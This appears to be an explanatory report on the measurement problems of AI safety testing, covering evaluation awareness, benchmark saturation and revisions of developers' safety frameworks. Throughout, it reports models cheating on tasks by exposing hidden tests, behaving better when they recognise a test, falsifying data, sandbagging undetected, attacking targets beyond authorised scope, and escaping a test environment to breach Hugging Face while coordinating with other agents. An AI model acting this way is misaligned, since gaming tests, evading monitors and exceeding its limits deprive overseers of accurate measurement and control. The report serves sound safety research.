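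*Cheating* means raising a score by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the task's rules. It can make a capability score too high if testers miss it and credit the model with a skill it hasn't shown. The score can also be too low if testers catch the cheating and record a failure on a task the model could have solved honestly.

### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) encountered the scoring problem in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI's public release. It estimated the model's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate, using its standard software tasks, which take skilled people between a few minutes and a day or so. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted source code that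 gave the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work it skipped. Counting it as success assumes that the model could have, and gives a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that contribute most to the estimate. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. More runs would not have resolved the differences between them, because they result from different rules for scoring the same runs. Rewriting the instructions might help,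 since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but this evidence is much weaker than a measurement. Cheating could have affected the other benchmarks too, and the model could have departed from the trend.

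METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported it, so METR thought that worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. It accepted that a later model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A standard test before release can't show whether a model behaves better or just hides its misconduct better, so METR now proposes to study developers' internal incidents and whether training suppresses the evidence.

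### How often models recognise tests

The usual measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model's *reasoning trace*, the text it writes while working towards an answer, mentions being tested. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, that rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training. The two sets of figures come from different tests, so only the direction is comparable.

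Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting. On one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a two-hundredfold reduction. Apollo said, however, that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because awareness was high and the testing period was short. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo had already cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

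A model can recognise a test without writing about it, so these rates are lower bounds. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues looked for an upper bound by asking models directly. They showed 12 models a total of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured performance. Their main statistic, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and telling them apart perfectly gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored highest in its family.

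Part of that success may come from recognising the type of task, since the test transcripts were mostly short questions and answers, while the real ones included a larger share of long coding sessions. The result also depended on which model had written the real transcripts, and every model tested rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. The method also assumes that models answer the questions honestly, which nobody has checked. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it isn't confined to American models.

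### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model's awareness of being tested does not spoil the result if the model behaves the same either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that when reasoning models mention being in a test, it has little effect on what they do. Other studies have found large effects, some in an unexpected direction.

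*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how six models acted in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checks whether an agent respects a warning or restriction it meets. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and in 5 to 24 per cent of real cases.

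Success depended on the purpose that a model attributed to the test. When its reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, 61.3 per cent of runs succeeded. When it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, only 22.8 per cent did, presumably because the models treated a genuine warning as a planted instruction. Those figures alone could reflect differences between easy and hard cases, so Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment. Telling agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose substantially raised the success rate, and telling them the wrong one substantially lowered it. The experiment is stronger evidence than the size of the gap, because they matched tests to real cases only approximately.

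A newer model has behaved better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The added line hints at the purpose of the test, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one kind of task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds up, a model could look much more honest in a test it recognises, taking the shortcut about a fifth as often, and a finding that awareness was harmless in one version may not apply to the next.

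When a model recognises a test, its misconduct can also be harder to interpret. AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded the internet more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI says that if Astra attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave with real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described real systems as simulated before exceeding their limits, so a model's belief that its targets are fake offers little reassurance.

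### Can a test look exactly like real use?

The most direct countermeasure is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now starts some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI goes further with a method called deployment simulation. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending. Another AI model imitated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed workspace.

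Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73 for serious misbehaviour, meaning conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, for conduct that formed part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/n rule for clean results, Astra's rate of such conduct is below about 1 in 18,000 tasks of this kind, provided the monitor would have caught it.

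The simulation was good but not perfect. OpenAI showed Sol pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. Sol chose Astra's simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a perfect imitation. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6 per cent of simulated runs, and Sol's did in 2.8 per cent. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags.

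Those results support the view that careful designers can keep tests indistinguishable from real use. A test that replays real work doesn't need an implausible office or a suspiciously convenient password. OpenAI also found that models reasoned about grading and monitoring at nearly the same rate in its simulation and in real use, which made it more confident in the method.

There are three reasons to doubt that building tests from real conversations solves the problem. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that each generation of models gets better at spotting tests, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal even simulations built from real conversations. An older model acting as judge may miss clues that a newer one notices. Replayed conversations also keep traces of whichever model wrote the earlier turns. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations,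 the model that wrote the original messages still affected how realistic the result seemed. Replacing the ending therefore doesn't remove every clue, though this doesn't prove that a model can recognise a replay.

The third difficulty would remain even if tests imitated real traffic perfectly. Real traffic contains few chances to do something catastrophic, so a test built from it mostly measures ordinary misconduct. To find out how a model would treat such a rare opportunity, testers have to invent one, and its rarity gives the model a reason to suspect a test. Business Standard reports that Anthropic therefore plans to keep other lines of argument alongside realistic tests.

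Testers can instead measure how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, as peralice did, by running the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. If the difference were small, a company could rely on a test even when the model recognizes it. The company would have to repeat the comparison for each new model, and a model that had already guessed it was being tested would show little difference whether or not recognition affected its behavior.

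### Training out a false failure

Making a test realistic helps less against sandbagging, because a model can recognise a virology question in any setting. Testers can instead train the model further on practice questions from the same field, rewarding correct answers, and see whether its score rises sharply. Suppose M scores 20 per cent, and brief training on 50 questions raises that to 45. If the same training raises a comparable older model only from 20 to 24, M probably had the ability already.

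The comparison matters because training can teach a model a new skill as well as uncover one it already had. The distinction makes little difference to a company worried about thieves, who could also retrain the model, but it is crucial to a company that wants to know whether its model deceives testers. The method also requires practice tasks with answers that testers can check, and these are scarcest for work beyond what experts can do. If M's score doesn't change, M may lack the ability, or the training may have been too short or badly chosen.

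### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads this activity, on six models. In all six, it separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A probe can succeed by detecting a difference in writing style that doesn't affect the model's behavior, so a stronger experiment changes the activity and checks whether the behavior changes too. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that adjusting the model's internal activity made it behave in a test as it did with real users. The researchers knew what difference to look for because they had trained it into the model,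 but a company testing a model without this deliberate training would not.

Anthropic has used readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internals to study whether the model recognises tests. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, an automated judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, readers can't tell whether to trust the audit's other results less, or by how much. Outsiders can seldom measure the effect themselves, since few have access to a commercial model's internals.

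### Reading the reasoning

Most of the evidence on awareness and cheating comes from reasoning traces, which are easy to read and often explicit. Traces that don't mention either are harder to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. That could mean that the model recognized tests less often, or that it recognized them and didn't write it down.

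OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning traces were less informative than Sol's. In its standard tests, a second model reads the trace and tries to work out what the first model did, and it succeeded less often with Astra than with Sol. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter traces, some of them nearly empty, but on a few tests the difference remained when the traces were equally long. OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform on a test without detection when instructed to do so. That result shows what Astra can do under instruction, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. Still, finding no sign of sandbagging in Astra's reasoning is weak evidence that none took place.

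The decline also weakens some other checks. The monitor that counted 34 serious flags against Astra relied on Astra's reasoning to judge misconduct. OpenAI's correction for awareness removed only the tasks where a model had mentioned a test in writing. If Astra writes down less of what affects its choices, both figures and the comparison with Sol, whose reasoning was easier to read, could be too favourable to Astra.

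## Why do safety tests go out of date so quickly?

M's company has checked its virology questions, got the best score it could from M and looked for signs that M was hiding something. A year later it trains a successor that answers nearly every question correctly. The test shows that the new model is above the 35 per cent threshold, but not how far above. The company needs to know because a much more capable model may need much stronger protections.

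A test is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Such a test can hide large differences between models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 92.6 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 93.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer benchmark, the same two models scored 21.4 and 52.6.

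### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. It began with 50 research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, and by 12 September 2026 AI models had solved every problem at least once. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent that month, which matches 40 of the 41 unpublished problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

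Epoch AI changed its FrontierMath Tier 4 test while scores were rising. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems in that tier.

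The models improved enormously, and the 19 faults explain little of the rise in their scores. Even if every fault had made the grader reject right answers, limiting the highest possible score on the original set to 62 per cent, a score of 5 per cent on all 50 problems would be only about 8 per cent on the 31 sound ones.

A very hard test probably saturates quickly because its questions are similarly difficult. Models score near zero until they reach that level, then answer most of the questions correctly within a few releases. A test with a wider range of difficulty lasts longer, but it has fewer questions at each level, so it measures any one model less precisely.

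Epoch's replacement shows how hard it is to set a new test at the right difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. For each problem, a model has a budget of $300 to write a proof that a computer can check. Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none. The new test therefore can't distinguish between those four, just as the old one can't distinguish between models that score close to 100 per cent.

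Epoch AI's *AI in math* says that designers of new reasoning tests have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who outperform the models. FrontierMath Erdős gives up the last one and relies on a computer to check proofs. Hacking tests can do this too, because testers can check whether an attack works. Many questions in biology tests have no such check, so once models outperform the experts, testers may be unable to tell a brilliant answer from a wrong one.

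### Running out of long tasks

METR's time-horizon test ran into a different limit, a shortage of long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so in 2026 METR could say only that the 50 per cent time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours".

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50 per cent. If the model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data, and five tasks are too few to locate it. Three successes in five attempts could come from a true success rate anywhere from 23 to 88 per cent.

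A lower bound of 16 hours shows that a model has crossed an 8-hour threshold, but not that it is below a 40-hour threshold. A developer needs this second kind of claim before it can release a model without extra protections.

METR could add longer tasks, but if time horizons double every four months, extending the longest tasks from 16 hours to 40 would keep the suite useful for only about five more months. Writing those tasks and having skilled people complete them for comparison could easily take that long.

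### Leaked answers and look-alike practice

*Contamination* means that test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. OpenAI worried that this had happened with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent on it. OpenAI then built a version using flaws from June to August 2026, and Astra scored 39.0.

The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination explains an unknown part of that 61-point drop. Testing an older model, trained before either set of flaws became public, could separate the two causes. If its score fell too, the newer flaws would be harder to exploit.

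Testers can also check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on questions its developer has seen with its scores on questions the developer hasn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those 28 and 55 per cent of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. If OpenAI's access had helped the model, it should have scored higher on the 28. With so few problems, the check could miss a modest effect, and it can't detect leaks that exposed both groups equally.

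Training can also prepare a model for a test without showing it the questions. Developers now train models with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that the training tasks increasingly resemble benchmarks. Any task defined precisely enough to be graded automatically can also be used for training. Harbor, a leading platform for testing agents, is also a training platform.

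A model that has memorised a test's answers scores lower on new questions. But new questions in the same format don't reveal whether a model has practised similar tasks, so testers need a different kind of task for that. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a model that always guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Guessing raises its score on multiple-choice medical exams but could harm patients if a doctor relied on its answers.

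Training a model on tasks similar to those in a safety test mostly causes false alarms when the test measures dangerous abilities. It does more harm when the test measures conduct, because the model may look trustworthy and still behave badly in situations its training didn't cover.

### Uses that older tests never posed

A test can also go out of date because people start using models differently. Kapoor and colleagues describe a project in which Claude agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for about $20,000. In another, hundreds of agents wrote a million-line web browser. A test in which one agent works for half an hour can't show how agents behave after a week, or what they do together.

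The software around a model also changes. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job, and planned to make it the default within weeks. Most earlier agents, including those in AISI's token study, had to rely on summaries of their own work. Results from such agents may understate what the newer product can do on long tasks.

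In July 2026, a failure during testing revealed a gap in the tests. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. METR found that hundreds of agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages and joined the attack.

OpenAI responded with a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But Astra sometimes attacked outside targets in AISI's simulated hacking exercises. The set-ups differ, but passing a test modelled on the last incident may mainly show that the developer has fixed that particular failure.

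### Studies of superseded models

Independent studies often describe models that better ones have already replaced. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured this delay. It collected 112,303 academic records from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, then used an AI model to identify 18,574 papers that tested them on practical work in fields such as medicine, law and coding.

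For 12,668 of these papers, they could compare the best model in the paper with the best one available at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and fixes GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In early 2026 the most common model in new papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

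The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers with readable full text gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a delay of 180 days between testing and publication for the rest. If the true delay were a year, the median gap would be 3.8 points, and with no delay it would be 14.8. In the 746 papers that gave a date and a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more carefully done than most, so their median may not be typical.

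The gap could widen because research has slowed down or because models are improving faster. *Frontier Lag* doesn't separate these causes, but it cites Bin Tareaf and colleagues' study of 11,628 publications on language models in medicine, in which the time between a model's release and a paper's publication also grew.

Testing an old model isn't necessarily a mistake, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not check whether newer models would have changed any result. The harm comes when readers apply the results to current systems. In about 52 per cent of abstracts, the conclusions were about "AI" in general. Only 21 per cent of the full papers that tested models capable of extended reasoning reported whether it was switched on, so readers often can't tell whether the method was outdated too.

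The audit covered applied research in general, but safety research has the same problem. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and tested models from mid-2025. By the time such a trial is published, a government may be deciding about models two or three releases newer.

### How an update breaks the record

When testers correct or extend a test, its new scores become harder to compare with its old ones. For example, METR updated its time-horizon tasks from version 1.0 to version 1.1, and Costa compared the results of seven models tested on both. If one model's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one.

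Joining the two sets of results into a single trend would therefore make progress appear to speed up by about a fifth at the point where the test changed. The new version may well be more accurate, but the acceleration would still be false. With only seven models, the 95 per cent interval for this effect runs from 2 to 39 per cent.

The most direct remedy is to run old models on the new test. Epoch reran a selection of recent, high-scoring models after it raised its token budget. In January 2026, it found two faulty Tier 4 problems. It could regrade saved answers to one of them, but the other had an error in the question itself, so Epoch reran it on every model that had scored above 10 per cent. Regrading saved answers costs almost nothing, but when a question changes, the models have to answer it again, and developers sometimes withdraw old models.

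Testers can also keep some tasks unchanged when they revise a test. These *anchor tasks* show whether a new model scores higher because it is better or because the rest of the test has become easier. They need to cover a range of difficulty, and testers have to protect them from leaks. If a new model has seen the anchors in training, it will look more capable than it is, which will make the new questions look harder than they are.

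### Putting two tests on one scale

*Item-response models*, which come from educational testing, use shared tasks or shared test-takers to put different tests on a common scale. The simplest version gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty. If p is the chance of a right answer, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Suppose M's company writes a harder virology test, and that the questions within each test are equally difficult. If the company sets the old test's difficulty at 0, M's score of 38 per cent on that test gives it an ability of −0.5, and its successor N's score of 80 per cent gives N an ability of 1.4. On the new test, M scores 12 per cent and N scores 47 per cent. Both results give the new test a difficulty of about 1.5. The company can now convert scores between the two tests, even for a third model, P, which has taken only the new one.

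| | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's threshold | 35% | 11% (converted) | −0.6 |
| M | 38% | 12% | −0.5 |
| N | 80% | 47% | 1.4 |
| P | 93% (converted) | 75% | 2.6 |

A threshold of 35 per cent on the old test corresponds to 11 per cent on the new one. If the company had kept 35 in its rules, it would have accidentally made the threshold much less strict. The new test also separates N and P by 28 points, compared with 13 on the old one.

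But the new test is less precise near the threshold. A score of 11 out of 100 could correspond to an old-test score anywhere from about 23 to 51, so the company should keep the old questions for models that might be close to the threshold.

The conversion worked because M and N agreed on how much harder the new test was. If it had been 0.5 harder according to M's result and 1.5 harder according to N's, no single shift would have fitted both, and the two tests might have been measuring somewhat different abilities. Costa warns that such scales can be unstable when they rely on results from few or closely related models. He estimates that testers would need to run roughly 23 to 31 models on both versions of a test to detect a 10 per cent distortion between them, although fewer might be enough if they were chosen to cover the whole range of scores.

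### Keeping the questions secret

Testers can slow contamination by keeping their questions private. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched a voluntary programme called AI Technology Evaluation, in which outside experts contribute unpublished data and developers submit models for testing. NIST plans to expand the programme to hundreds of tests in four phases and to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026).

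The programme is still small. It began with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos, so none directly measures a dangerous ability. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that performance on these tasks may not carry over to others.

A test stays secret only if the developer can't record the questions while its model answers them. For data security, Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company's servers instead of DeepSeek's own. The connection failed so often that Epoch used a random sample of 100 of the easier FrontierMath problems, which made the score less precise.

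Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. FrontierMath's problems were nearly all private, and Epoch's corrected version addressed errors in 42 per cent of them. Publishing retired questions, or letting a few outside experts inspect current ones, would expose some errors without giving away the whole test. Secrecy also doesn't prevent a test from saturating, as FrontierMath's Tier 4 did.

### What a saturated test can still measure

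A test that nearly every new model passes can still show how reliably a model succeeds. On SRE-Bench, in which a model works out how software functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 99.2 per cent of tasks within four attempts but 88.0 per cent in a single attempt. The four-attempt score has almost no room to improve, but the single-attempt score means Astra might succeed four times in a row on as few as 60 per cent of tasks.

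Testers can also measure efficiency by finding the smallest budget at which a model still passes. Two models might both score 98 per cent on a hacking test while one uses a tenth as many tokens as the other, and that difference would matter to an attacker. OpenAI already reports time alongside scores on one test of computer use. In its simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75.

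Old tests also show when a new model has become worse at something, as AISI's did, and they help track weaker models. M's old virology test may be useless for the company's next flagship but still show when a model that anyone can download reaches M's level. After that, refusals and monitoring on M no longer keep that level of help from anyone who can run the free model.

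## How can a framework be revised without being weakened?

Suppose a free model has caught up with M, and staff at M's company propose dropping the monitoring and refusals on M, which they consider no longer useful. The staff may be right. But the change would also save the company money, and nobody outside the company has to approve it. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company is correcting its framework or weakening it for convenience.

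A revision can change four parts of a rule: the threshold, the trigger for testing, the effort required of testers, and the consequence of a bad result. A company can tighten one part while loosening another. If M's company lowered its threshold from 35 per cent to 30 but replaced "must not release" with "will consider delaying release", the new rule would look stricter but bind the company less.

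### When to reopen the rules

The simplest trigger for a revision is a date. Another is growth in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2024 version required a full round of tests after a fourfold increase. A company could also reconsider its rules at that point. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in an illustration from Anthropic, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. But a compute trigger can miss progress that needs little extra training. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without much additional training.

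A company can also reopen its rules after an event, such as a jump in capability, an incident or the saturation of an important test. The events of 2026 show how these options differ. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the public release of Claude Fable 5 in June, which the US Commerce Department ordered suspended within days. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one day after reaching them. The table assumes a yearly review on 1 January and six-monthly reviews on 1 January and 1 July.

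| Event in 2026 | Wait for a yearly review | Wait for a six-monthly review | Would an event-based rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February: Anthropic reports growing difficulty in ruling out a threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 | Nearly 11 months | Nearly 5 months | Only if an inconclusive result counts as an event |
| June: Fable 5 reaches the public | 6 to 7 months | Up to 1 month | Yes, for a jump in capability |
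| July: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 5 to 6 months | 5 to 6 months | Yes, but after the damage |
| 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical level | Nearly 5 months | Nearly 5 months | Yes |
| 12 September: models have solved all of FrontierMath Tier 4 | Over 3 months | Over 3 months | Yes, if saturation counts |

A yearly rule would have missed everything until 2027, and a six-monthly rule would have been no faster for events after 1 July, including the two that mattered most to OpenAI.

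An event-based rule prompts a review sooner than a fixed date does, but only if someone notices the event. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A saturated test can also hide a jump in capability. In February there was no dramatic event, and the evidence only became less clear. A fixed date is a useful backstop for slow changes like that one, and events can bring the review forward.

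### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic revised its policy often, publishing nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. How the revisions changed its promises matters more than how many there were.

In the first version of its framework, Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). A year later, it published the shortfalls it had found in its own compliance. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several answers, and tests in one field had not been designed to establish a required safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute.

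Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of improving the tests, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and the company deserves credit for publishing its compliance failures. But doubling the interval went further than a three-day delay in testing required, since a short grace period would have covered it.

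Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, when version 2.2 stopped requiring one of its security standards to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few employees. Critics can check this argument against the threat model, which makes it more useful than a general appeal to flexibility.

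Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the unconditional pledge to pause. Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

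In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two cases, both involving a model that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risks and its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither case covers a close race with one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change.

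Other parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk from rivals, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company. This resembles the escape clause that METR suggested in 2023, under which a developer could continue if it openly admitted that continuing wasn't safe. But METR's clause was an exception to a promise to stop, and Anthropic has removed that promise.

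Most critics consider version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy looser than the older policy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asks Anthropic to reverse the change. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He also credits the older policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

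The thresholds changed too. Until February 2026, one threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling it out required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. The threshold for automated research in the July version is much higher. A model reaches it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic partly makes up for this with a separate category for models that could sabotage their developer's work, where it expects to show that they won't. But the company still stopped using a threshold at about the time it could no longer easily show that its models were below it.

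### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced its original Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the new version has a sharper focus and stronger requirements for reducing risk. The company removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which it said had played no part in its work, and stopped tracking persuasion because it didn't meet the company's definition of severe harm. It also made AI self-improvement a separate tracked danger.

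The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework includes a clause for the situation M's company faces. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions demand more of OpenAI than an unexplained change would, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

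OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was possibly at that level already, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version, which didn't describe the protections a Critical model would need. OpenAI therefore had to decide what protections would be adequate while it already had a valuable model waiting.

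Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023. OpenAI said it was revising the framework because models had become risky to train and test, as well as to release. The company had not monitored some training and testing in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

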